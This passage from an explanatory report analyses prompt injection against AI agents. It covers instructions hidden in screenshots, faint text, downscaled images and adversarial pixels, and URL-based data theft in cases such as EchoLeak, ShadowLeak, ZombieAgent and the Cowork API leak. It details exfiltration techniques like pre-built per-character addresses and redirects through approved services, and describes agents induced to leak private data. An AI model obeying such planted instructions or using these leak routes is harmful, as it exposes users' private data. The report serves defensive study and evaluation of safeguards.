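Another explanation is that the attack is new, so fixed tests don't yet include it. BioShocking first leads the agent through several steps that make the harmful one seem like part of a game, rather than relying on a single hidden command. Gray Swan's March competition gave the agent only one turn after the injection, so it couldn't have measured the full effect of an attack like this. Developers can add BioShocking to their training once they know about it, but LayerX's report that Anthropic's patch failed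 suggests blocking one example may not be enough.

Some flaws are in the software around the model. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents a page on one site from reading the contents of another. An agent can read both and carry information between them. The LayerX and Trail of Bits attacks both exploited this with redirects. The agent opened what looked like another page on the attacker's site and was redirected to the user's private account. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It doesn't name the tested products because the affected vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure.

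A safeguard can also fail because the product doesn't apply it everywhere. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes a test by Rein Security. The retailer filtered messages in the assistant's chat window more strictly than those in its search field, so the researchers used the search field. The assistant could have scored very well on a test that attacked only the chat window.

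Attackers may not need prompt injection. In March 2026, The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reported that the security firm Codewall had broken into the platform through SQL injection. The database held the assistant's instructions, which Codewall said an attacker could have rewritten. Training a model to distrust outside text would not help against this, because the model would receive the altered text as instructions from its developer.

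Finally, researchers publish their successes. A demonstration video can look the same whether the attack works every time or once in 1,000 attempts, so it shows only that the attack worked at least once. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of failures.

LayerX's result is stronger than a single success because the same puzzle worked on six products. If the puzzle had a 1% chance of working on each product and LayerX tried each once, the chance of six successes would be one in a trillion. Either the attack worked far more than 1% of the time or LayerX needed many attempts. One carefully developed attack can succeed often even when the average across a benchmark of hundreds of attacks is low.

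Commercial interests also affect what gets published. LayerX, which Akamai has bought, sells browser security and so has an incentive to publicize successful attacks. AI developers have the opposite incentive, to choose tests on which their products look safe. These incentives don't make either side's results false, but neither side has selected a representative sample of the attacks users face.

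The published rates are therefore probably too high for stock injections on ordinary web pages and can be much too low for an attack designed for a particular product.

### What it would take to measure a real-world rate

A real-world counterpart to the laboratory success rate would be:

real-world success rate = injections that caused a harmful action ÷ injections that agents encountered

Nobody outside the developers can calculate how often attacks on real products succeed, because doing so requires private logs of what agents read and did. Developers couldn't get the rate from user complaints, since some successful attacks go unnoticed. Counting only the injections that their detectors flag would leave out the ones the detectors miss.

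Auditors would need to examine a random sample of sessions, including sessions that raised no alarm. If a successful injection occurred in one session in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading that many private sessions would be expensive and intrusive. Auditors could read fewer by oversampling sessions in which an agent read outside content and then sent data, spent money or deleted something. They could then weight the results to estimate the rate for all sessions.

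Developers would also need to publish how many sessions their agents ran and how many injections those agents encountered. The number of sessions matters because a rise in reported attacks could just mean that more people were using agents. The results would be most useful if developers reported them separately for each surface.

A useful incident report would identify the product, the model that responded, the active safeguards and the agent's permissions. It would also record the user's request, the source of the injected text, the harmful action, and how much money or data the victim lost and recovered. Failed attacks belong in the same records, because the attack success rate can't be calculated without them. Demonstrations need a separate category.

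Most importantly, the report should say whether text from an outsider caused the AI system to act. In Binance's case, it would need to explain whether the attackers operated the internal tool on 20 October by planting instructions in something it read, by typing commands into it as an employee, or by exploiting an ordinary software flaw.

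## Why do instructions in images get past defences built for text?

A filter that searches text for injected instructions can't find one that exists only as pixels. Many agents work from screenshots, so an advertisement, a product photo or a scanned invoice can contain the attacker's instructions. Researchers call this multimodal injection, a term that also covers audio.

A text filter never receives an instruction in an image, but the model does. A model that has learned to ignore injected text may or may not ignore the same words in an image. The evidence is mixed, though when researchers give models the same instruction in both forms, the models usually follow the image version less often.

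### How an agent sees a page

Web agents can view a page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and some combine these views, according to *BrowseSafe++*. HTML is the code that defines the page. The accessibility tree is a simplified list of buttons, links and labels that browsers produce for screen readers.

Text and images enter the model by different routes. The software splits text into tokens and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. It usually resizes an image to fit the model's limits, then cuts it into small squares called patches. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel screenshot gives 4,096 patches if each is 16 pixels wide, though many models merge neighbouring ones. The vision encoder converts the patches into vectors of the same length as those for text tokens, and the software inserts them into the same sequence. The model's layers then process text and image vectors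 together.

A text filter can search an email for the word "forward", but in a screenshot the word is a pattern spread over a few image patches, and no step converts it to a string. The filter would check only the rest of the page, or nothing if the agent uses screenshots alone.

Training could still protect a model that has learned to treat everything a tool returns as untrusted, since that should include screenshots. But if the model has only memorised what suspicious sentences look like as text tokens, it may not recognise them as image patches.

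The encoder also makes an instruction harder to remove once it is inside the model. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, by preventing every other position in the sequence from drawing on the positions that held the injected command. When the command was text, the success rate of one attack fell from 83% to zero. When it was an image, the rate fell only from 79% to 76%, and it reached zero only when the researchers blocked the whole page. The encoder had already mixed information from the command into the vectors for other parts of the page. At least in this model, a defence would need to erase the words from the pixels before encoding rather than delete their vectors afterwards.

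### Readable text and pop-ups

The simplest multimodal injection is an instruction written as ordinary text in an image. The attacker needs a place to put the image but doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the method works on closed commercial models.

An early test, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), added clickable pop-ups to the screens of agents built on five closed models. It used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 72 from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked it in 86% of steps on average.

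That attacker had a large advantage because each pop-up's wording matched the user's request. Zhang, Yu and Yang also tried a generic virus alert that required no knowledge of the request. On OSWorld, GPT-4 Turbo clicked it in 90.0% of steps when it had only screenshots, and in 58.3% when it also received the alert's words through the accessibility tree. The researchers suspect that safety training on text made the model more cautious when it received the words as text.

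The agent with the accessibility tree also had numbered tags on the screen. But the two agents clicked the tailored pop-ups almost equally often (93.3% and 91.8%), so the tags probably don't explain the difference. This is some evidence that caution learned from text did not carry over to images in 2024.

Newer models were not always safer. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested visual injections on five platforms. On its Amazon pages, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 31.7% against its successor, Sonnet 3.7.

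High success rates can also come from an easy test. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that 12 different instructions written across photographs succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. But Chen, Tsai and colleagues point out in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) that the model had no competing task from a user. When they asked three leading closed models a real question about a document, plain instructions in the image succeeded at most 18% of the time.

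Chen, Tsai and colleagues then built an automated attacker that revised the text in the image after each response. In each of 100 tasks, it had up to 1,600 attempts to make the model call a particular tool with exact arguments. A single attempt worked in 4% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With revision, the rates rose to 47%, 47% and 85%. When the goal was to reveal private data that the developer had told the model to protect, the attacker succeeded in at least 90% of tasks against all three models.

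Keeping a model closed limits attackers but doesn't remove the threat, because an attacker who can't query it can develop images against another model. Images developed against Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 call the tool in 20% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro do so in 39%.

### Text that people cannot see

An attacker can write text in almost the same colour as its background. A person sees an empty area, but the model can pick up the slight difference in pixel values. Brave demonstrated this in 2025 with screenshots taken by an AI browser. The attacker must know that the agent uses screenshots, and can test how faint the text can be.

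The colour of the text matters here, unlike in the inbox attack, because the model has to recognise the letters in the screenshot. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) proposes automatically generating images that contain instructions to test agents, but gives no success rate for them.

Making text harder to see can weaken an attack. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the size of the text in page images given to Qwen3-VL-8B. Enlarging the font from 20 to 32 pixels raised the success rate of one attack by more than 25 percentage points, and so did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels. They didn't test faint colours, but using them to hide text from people would probably weaken an attack too.

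### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Trail of Bits showed in 2025 that an image can look harmless at full size but reveal an instruction when software shrinks it for the model. If the software shrinks a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, each new pixel replaces a 4 × 4 block of 16 old ones. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the entire small image and leaves 94% of the original photo unchanged.

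Other methods blend several pixels into one, which makes the attacker's calculation harder. They still give some pixels more weight than others, so the attacker can concentrate the changes on those pixels.

The attacker has to know or guess the scaling method and the final size, and could learn both by uploading test images. The attack doesn't require the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so it can work on closed products. A developer can prevent it by rejecting oversized images instead of shrinking them, though this is somewhat inconvenient for users.

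### Pixel changes with no words

An attacker with access to a model's weights can calculate how to adjust each pixel of an image to make a chosen output more likely. The result may look like noise or a meaningless patch. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) separates these attacks from written instructions because altered pixels can change which link or button an agent selects, even though the image contains no instruction that software could find by reading text perfectly.

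*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested optimised patches on open computer-use agents in 600 cases. The patch produced the attacker's chosen output in 84.5% of cases, but the attack succeeded from start to finish in only 20.3%. The software still had to convert the output into a valid action and execute it.

These attacks currently work poorly on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't obtain. Chen, Tsai and colleagues used open models to prepare images, then tested them on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the three methods never worked, and the third succeeded at most 10% of the time.

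Altered images transfer better between image classifiers than between language models that accept images, and Chen, Tsai and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs explains the difference. A classifier with K labels has K possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible outputs of length L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token tool call is one of 10^100 possible sequences, and one wrong character can make the call fail. A precise tool call is therefore a difficult target, but an attack that only needs the agent to click the wrong link may transfer more easily.

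### The same instruction in both forms

To measure the effect of the image itself, researchers need to keep the instruction and the task the same and change only whether the instruction is text or an image. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way, beginning with harmless pairs of conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in French and another to answer in German. When given only one instruction, six models followed it almost every time in either form. When one instruction was text and the other was an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text.

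The researchers then tested attacks placed in either a document supplied by the user or tool results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. For the strongest test, they pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts, who worked for 144 hours in total. They replayed every attack in both forms on AgentDojo's banking tasks and counted a case as broken if any attack worked.

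| Model and test | As text | As an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, fixed attacks in documents | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed attacks in AgentDojo | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, pooled attacks | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, pooled attacks | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5, pooled attacks | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, pooled attacks | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, pooled attacks | 100.0% | 97.8% |

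In these tests, attacks in images never succeeded more often than attacks in text, but the difference was small for the two most robust models and the least robust one. Fixed attacks also succeeded less often when the researchers converted them from text to audio. The success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% against GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% against Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Most of those instructions are text, while images appear mainly as things to describe. In the open model Qwen3.5-9B, instruction tuning raised the attack success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for text, but only from 0% to 4.8% for images.

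Liu, Xu and colleagues placed commands in 191 documents and gave the documents to six models as text and as page images. Difficulty reading the images doesn't explain the results. In a smaller test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could copy out more than 90% of the image commands that asked it to add a marker or change the format of its answer, but it obeyed far fewer of them.

Averages can hide serious exceptions, however. Qwen3-VL-8B added an attacker's marker to its answer in 74% of the text cases and 5% of the image cases. When the command was to replace the answer, it did so in 99% of the text cases and 78% of the image cases. Trying several wordings also helped the attacker. In a version of the test with the command on its own page, using eight wordings instead of one cut the gap between text and images for adding a marker from 37 percentage points to 3.

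### When images help the attacker

Attackers choose the form that works best against a particular target, so a lower average success rate for images is only limited reassurance. Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, a user-installed agent that can connect to the chat service Discord and whose prompts warn the model not to obey outside content. Text alone, revised over up to 1,600 steps, succeeded in none of the 100 cases against GPT-5.5 and in 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple text message combined with an optimised image succeeded in 90% and 100%, respectively. The combined attack also worked on a real OpenClaw agent.

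This shows that an attack that fails as text can succeed when delivered in an image. The image format may not account for the whole increase, because the image attack also used a different strategy from the text attack.

Agents that read both a screenshot and a text description of the interface face a similar problem, because the same planted instruction can reach them twice. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 108 cases on simulated Android phones, with the instruction placed in the screenshot, the text description, or both. In 30 cases, the instruction worked only when it appeared in both. Giving it twice in one form was less effective than giving it once in each, so repetition doesn't fully explain the increase. The cases share tasks and goals, so these 30 are weaker evidence than 30 independent cases would be.

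If the result holds more widely, a text filter still helps an agent that uses both views, because it removes one of the two copies.

### What the Fable 5.1 results can and cannot show

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 appear to show that images are the main weakness. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 4.1% in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

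But the surfaces also differ in their tasks, the actions that count as harmful and the attacks people wrote for them. In the earlier scenarios Dziemian and colleagues described, for example, computer-use agents moderated content and handled bookings, while coding agents worked on software projects.

Part of the difference could also come from which model answered, since Anthropic says the older Opus 4.8 handled about half of the coding runs but under 10% of the computer-use runs. Chance could explain part of it too, because only five attacks succeeded in all. In the Shade tests, the order of coding and computer use was reversed. Anthropic's browser test includes attacks in screenshots and attacks in page text, so publishing the two success rates separately would help isolate the effect of using an image.

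### Reading the text out of images first

One defence is optical character recognition (OCR), which converts writing in an image to text that a filter can check. Shrinking an image can reveal hidden instructions, so to catch them the software must run OCR on the resized image that the model will receive.

The OCR transcript should go only to the filter, because passing it to the agent could make the attack much stronger. When Liu, Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B transcripts in place of page images, the model followed 41.8% of the injected commands, compared with 1.1% when it was given the images, even though the transcripts contained recognition errors.

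Even if OCR transcribed an image perfectly, text defences would still miss some injected instructions and could disrupt legitimate tasks. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested three attacks written as ordinary text on GPT-5.4 mini, and at least one of them succeeded in 82.1% of cases. With a detector called DataSentinel, the rate was still 64.3%. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, lowered it to 32.1%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed correctly fell from 98% to 88%.

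OCR also misses attacks that alter pixels without adding words, and it may miss faint or distorted writing that the agent can read. Running it on every screenshot adds delay. Ordinary pages are full of commands such as "sign in" and "click here", so a strict filter would raise many false alarms.

### Classifiers that look at images

A detector can examine the screenshot directly. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for web agents and tests it with attacks in the screenshot, in the HTML or in both. An automated check confirms that each injected instruction appears where it was intended to. This is a good test design because a guard that uses only the screenshot or only the HTML can't do well on all the tests.

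An image classifier could detect suspicious layouts, such as a fake system alert, that a transcript of the image's text would leave out. But it takes more compute to run than a text filter, and attackers could try to fool its vision encoder too.

Anthropic's figures for its prompt injection probes don't show a consistent weakness on screenshots. For Claude Fable 5, probes reduced successful attacks by about 23% in computer use and 75% in coding with the older Shade. But for Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking off, they stopped most of the computer-use attacks that succeeded without them.

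### Training the model

Developers can include images that contain injected instructions in training. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) describes a training defence for images, video and speech. Its tests use conspicuous attacks, such as a block of black text on white beside an image. Nobody revised these attacks to beat the defence, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker.

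Training on text alone can also protect against instructions in images, if the training is good enough. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared two defended versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The one trained with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that uses simple simulated attacks, resisted most fixed text attacks. But the image attacker from *Repeat-After-Me* still succeeded against it 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the goal, compared with 80% to 100% against the undefended model.

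For the other version, the researchers used stronger attacks, found by an automated search. They also changed the training objective so that the model learns to respond to a poisoned input as the original model would have responded without the injection. After this training, the image attacker never succeeded at any of the three goals, even with 1,600 attempts per task. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about documents was 95.2%, compared with 96.0% before.

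The training included no visual attacks, so the model must have learned something more general than which strings to avoid. Adaptive text attacks also beat the earlier method more than 90% of the time in one test, so its failure wasn't specific to images. The two results suggest that whether a model also refuses injected instructions in images depends on how well it has learned to separate the user's request from outside data.

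The defence may be weaker than the test suggests. If the test used 100 tasks per goal, as the original attack did, the true attack success rate for each goal could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. Two of the researchers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, worked on both the attack and the defence, and an outsider might find a different attack that works. The defence also relies on software to mark data as untrusted, which is easy for a document from a stranger but harder for a screenshot that shows the user's own notes beside a stranger's advertisement.

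### Showing the user what the model sees

A product could display the exact image that the model receives. A user who uploads one photo might then notice an instruction that appears only after the image is shrunk. The display wouldn't expose very faint text or altered pixels, because those are designed to escape human notice.

Checking the preview would also take the user's attention. An agent that takes a new screenshot after every click can produce dozens in a few minutes, and people use agents so that they don't have to watch the screen, so the preview is more useful for uploads than for browsing.

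### Changing which view the agent gets

An agent that reads a page's structure and never receives images can't be affected by instructions that exist only in images, and text filters can check everything it reads. But HTML can contain hidden text that a screenshot wouldn't show, and models tend to obey text more readily than instructions in images. The agent also can't see charts, scanned documents or anything else that exists only as an image. Zhang, Yu and Yang note that many desktop programs don't provide this kind of structure and that accessibility trees can be slow to process.

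Zhang, Baroian and colleagues instead use images as a defence. Their system, Pictionary, converts all untrusted text into images, so that the model can still read the text but is less likely to follow instructions in it. The effect on performance depends on the task. On a set of real software problems, the share solved fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Haiku 4.5, but didn't change for Kimi-K2.6. Changing code requires exact copying, and one misread character can ruin an edit. Processing costs also rose, but never more than doubled.

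Pictionary gives no protection when the attacker's content is already an image, so it would suit an agent that reads emails as text better than one that works from screenshots. Limits enforced outside the model, such as a cap on payments, apply equally to both kinds of agent.

### Is the gap closing?

The success rate of attacks on Anthropic's computer-use models fell during 2026, which shows that models have become harder to hijack through screenshots. The *SecPO* result suggests that developers may not need a separate defence for every form of input. The highest success rates for image attacks on closed models come from tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since replaced those models, so these rates may overstate the risk from the newest ones.

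Progress against image injections could also reverse, because agents need to get better at acting on what they see. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions written in images. The training data contained no attacks, but the success rate of image injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points in all three. Training an agent to use a graphical interface could have the same effect unless it also teaches the agent whose instructions to follow.

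## How do restrictions on web addresses limit data theft?

An agent that has obeyed an injection still needs a way to send the attacker the stolen data, and one of the most common is fetching a web address. Developers can use ordinary software to restrict which addresses an agent may fetch. This can stop a theft even after an attacker has fooled the model.

### How fetching an address leaks data

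A web address, or URL, contains the name of a site, usually followed by a path to a page and sometimes by extra values. When a browser or an agent requests a page, it sends the path and values to the site's server, which usually records them in a log. An attacker who owns a site can therefore instruct an agent to request an address on that site with private data written into it, then read the data in the log. The page can be blank, and the attack works even if the agent can only read from the web and never submits a form.

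A single web address can carry enough data for a short email. An address with room for 2,000 characters of Base64, a standard encoding that holds 6 bits per character, could carry 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, in one request.

The simplest version of the attack requires the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and write what it found into a link in invisible characters. Researchers found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Amazon Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

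An image can leak data without a click, because a chat application usually loads it as soon as the answer containing it is displayed. Link previews can do the same, because many messaging apps request a linked page to get its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how an agent's reply can leak data this way as soon as it arrives. The agent OpenClaw was exposed in its default setup on Telegram, though its users can turn previews off. Software that posts to Slack can also disable Slack's previews of its links, as Willison (2024) noted.

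Finally, an agent can fetch the address itself with a browsing tool. The request may then come from the AI developer's servers, while a click comes from the user's browser and a preview often comes from the messaging company's servers. A safeguard in the browser can't block requests from these servers, so a product needs a check everywhere a request can start.

### Why a list of trusted sites is not enough

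A domain allowlist lists the only sites an agent may contact. Web applications often enforce one with a content security policy, which limits where the browser can load images and other material from. An allowlist blocks the simplest attack, in which data goes straight to an unapproved server.

Redirects are one way around restrictions on web addresses. Many legitimate sites have addresses that forward visitors elsewhere, and a check that looks only at the first site will approve a request that ends up on the attacker's server. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that included a redirect of this kind on Anthropic's claude.com. Software can check every destination in a chain of redirects, but that doesn't help when an approved service is itself used to send the data out.

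EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an approved service as a relay. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how researchers at Aim Security got past three safeguards. The attack began with an email that read like a request to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed it. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and wrote private data into the address of an image. Microsoft's software removed external links from Copilot's answers, but missed those written in a format that puts the address on a separate line from the link.

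The content security policy would still have blocked an image from an unknown server. But it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages to make previews, and this service would fetch any address it received. The researchers put the attacker's address inside a request to Teams, and the user only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question for Teams to pass the data on.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May. There was no evidence that criminals had used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. That is doubtful, because researchers had reported a ChatGPT data leak that required no click two years earlier.

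The Claude Cowork leak of January 2026 went through an approved service. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's machine. The virtual machine could contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own programming interface, or API. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release, describes a document with hidden instructions for the agent to upload a user's file through this API. The instructions included the attacker's API key, so the file went into the attacker's Anthropic account.

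The allowlist worked as designed, because the request went to Anthropic. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already described the same route out of Claude's code environment in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the flaw. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but a variant worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better.

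Anthropic then added a proxy, a program that all requests must pass through. It checks whose account a request uses as well as where the request is going, and it accepts only the access token issued to that session, so it rejects the attacker's key. According to InfoQ (2026), the broader lesson was that approving a domain gives an agent access to every function behind it.

Other products had similar gaps. Willison traces the Superhuman leak to a policy that allowed images from Google's document site, where Google Forms saves any data sent to it in a web address. The default allowlist in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public service that lets anyone create a page and log the requests to it. Salesforce's policy still listed an expired domain, so researchers bought it and received customer data there.

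An attacker may not need to see a server's log to receive stolen data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes a leak from Claude Code through Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face without asking the user, and Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker could publish several files, have the agent fetch some of them, and work out the data from the download counts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity.

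An allowlist therefore works best when it is short and its owner has checked what outsiders can do with each service on it. This is realistic for an agent that needs three company systems, but much harder for a browsing agent, whose users expect it to open almost any site.

### From image leaks to ready-made addresses

OpenAI's current approach developed over three years of attacks and fixes. Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023, but the company showed little interest in fixing it, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and in May 2023 Microsoft used a content security policy to block such images.

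OpenAI introduced its first check in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's interface checked with an OpenAI server that the image's address was safe. Willison (2023) called the solution half-baked, partly because the iPhone app didn't have it yet, and expected attackers to find ways around it. OpenAI hadn't published its criteria for safe addresses, but Rehberger worked some of them out by experiment and presented bypasses at a security conference in 2024.

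The check covered images, but ChatGPT could by then also open web pages itself. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported a leak from Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a malicious email that contained instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox, then look the person up on a supposed company website. The agent added these details to the site's web address and opened it. Radware found no restriction on such requests comparable to the one on images. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it.

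Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. The agent refused direct requests, and later opened the address but left out the personal data. It complied once the email told it to encode the data in Base64, supposedly for security. Radware says this version worked every time in repeated tests. The email about employee records that succeeded in 50% of OpenAI's tests appears to be the same email or a close variant, so the success rate probably depended on the exact wording or on the user's request.

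OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025 and stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that ChatGPT could only open links exactly as written. In September, Radware reported a way around this rule, which it describes in *ZombieAgent*. The malicious email contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit. To send a name, ChatGPT opened the address for each letter in turn, without altering any of them.

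OpenAI fixed this flaw on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would no longer open a link just because an email contained it. It could still open some links, such as those listed in a well-known public index. An attacker could still put ready-made addresses in an email, but ChatGPT would not open any created just for the attack.

### OpenAI's URL check, step by step

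OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published on 28 January, sets out the general rule. It replaces a judgement about whether a site is trustworthy with a narrower test of whether an exact address was already public. The check has four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
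2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, software compares the full address with the crawler's records.
3. If the address matches exactly, the agent loads it.
4. If there is no match, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The address loads only if the user chooses to open it.

The check works because the crawler has no access to users' secrets. If an injection makes the agent write a bank balance into an address, that address will almost certainly be new, and the agent can't load it unnoticed. Encoding the balance in Base64 doesn't help the attacker, because the software only checks whether the address is in the index and doesn't need to recognise private data. The check applies equally to well-known sites, so most of the tricks that defeat domain allowlists don't work with a newly written address.

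As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT makes one exception for addresses the user typed into a message, which it treats as safe for the rest of the chat. This helps users who want a summary of an unlisted page. But users also paste in emails and documents written by other people, and software that can't tell pasted text from typed text would approve the addresses in them too.

OpenAI guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the web addresses it fetches. It does not guarantee that a page is truthful, that the page contains no injection, or that browsing is safe in other ways. The check also can't stop an agent from sending data by another route, such as an email. The guarantee covers only quiet leaks because a user who approves the warning can still send the data.

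### How much can still leak?

An agent can also reveal information by choosing which public addresses to visit. Rehberger, who had described the trick in 2023, says OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. A large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for an injection to assign one to each letter and digit. The agent could then spell out the data by visiting pages in order, and the blog's owner could read it from the site's log.

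Information theory gives a limit on this kind of leak. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the attacker can observe requests for N approved addresses, each request shows which of the N the agent chose. A series of k requests can take N^k forms, so:

information leaked by k requests ≤ k × log₂ N bits

Suppose the secret is a random 16-character code of lower-case letters and digits, which has 36^16 possible values, or about 83 bits. With 36 addresses to choose from, each request carries at most 5.17 bits, so the agent needs 16 requests to send the code. With 1,024 addresses, each request carries at most 10 bits, so it needs nine. Adding addresses reduces the number of requests slowly, because halving it requires squaring the number of addresses. Sending the whole code in one request would require about 8 × 10^24 pages in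 the index.

Rehberger suggests two further restrictions, either caching pages for a few minutes or stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. A cache keeps a copy of each page and uses it for later visits, so the site doesn't receive the repeat requests. If the agent spelled "banana" through a cache, the attacker would see only "b", "a" and "n". About 98% of random 16-character codes contain a repeated character, so either restriction would break the simple method.

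But a better-designed code gets around both. With 36 addresses and no repeats, the agent has 36 choices for its first request, 35 for the second, and so on, so 18 requests can carry the 83 bits, only two more than before. Getting a model to convert the data into such a sequence reliably would be difficult. Radware found an easier method, which was to give each character a separate address for each position so that the agent never had to repeat one. A 16-character code then takes 576 addresses (36 × 16) but still only 16 requests. The position is part of the address, so the requests can also arrive out of order.

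The table compares the restrictions, assuming the attacker encodes the stolen data as efficiently as possible. The third row applies when the attacker cannot see repeated requests and the requests also arrive in an unpredictable order, so the attacker learns only which pages the agent visited.

| Restriction | 36 observable addresses | 1,024 observable addresses |
|---|---|---|
| URL check alone | 16 requests for the code | 9 requests |
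| No visible repeats | 18 requests | 9 requests |
| No visible repeats, order lost | Code can't get out; 36 bits at most | 11 requests |
| Cap of five requests | 26 bits at most | 50 bits at most |

Caching and a ban on repeats therefore matter mainly when the attacker has few addresses. A cap on requests limits the leak for any number of addresses, since an agent allowed m requests to N addresses can leak at most about m × log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, a cap of five would keep most of the 16-character code secret, but with 1,024 addresses, up to 60% of the code's information could leak. The same cap wouldn't protect a six-digit login code, which contains about 20 bits and can be leaked in four requests with 36 addresses or two with 1,024. Even with a single address, the attacker can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user has a certain illness, by seeing whether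 the agent visits that address.

A tight cap would also interfere with legitimate work, since a research agent may need to open dozens of pages. A separate limit for each site would be less disruptive, but an attacker can get around it by using several sites. A cap that resets with each conversation only slows down an attack that persists between conversations. Radware showed that a malicious file could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the feature that stores facts about a user. ChatGPT then leaked data every time the user sent a message.

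Caching could limit data theft further if the software gave the agent the crawler's stored copy of a page. No request would reach the site, so its owner would learn nothing from the agent's choice of page. The agent would get an older version of the page, which is fine for an encyclopedia article but useless for checking whether a flight is delayed.

Even without these additions, the URL check greatly reduces how much an attacker can steal. A new address could carry 12,000 bits in the earlier example, while a choice among 1,024 addresses carries 10 bits. At that rate, stealing a megabyte of email would take about 800,000 requests. In the formula for residual risk, the check mostly reduces the harm per success. It makes stealing a whole inbox impractical but protects a password much less.

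These limits assume that a request reveals only which address the agent chose. An attacker might also learn something from the time between requests, which would add to the total.

### The same leak in Claude

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's web fetch tool. Willison (2025) reports that Claude was not allowed to construct addresses itself and could fetch only those that had already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message, search results or pages it had fetched. Anthropic warned in its documentation that some risk of data theft remained.

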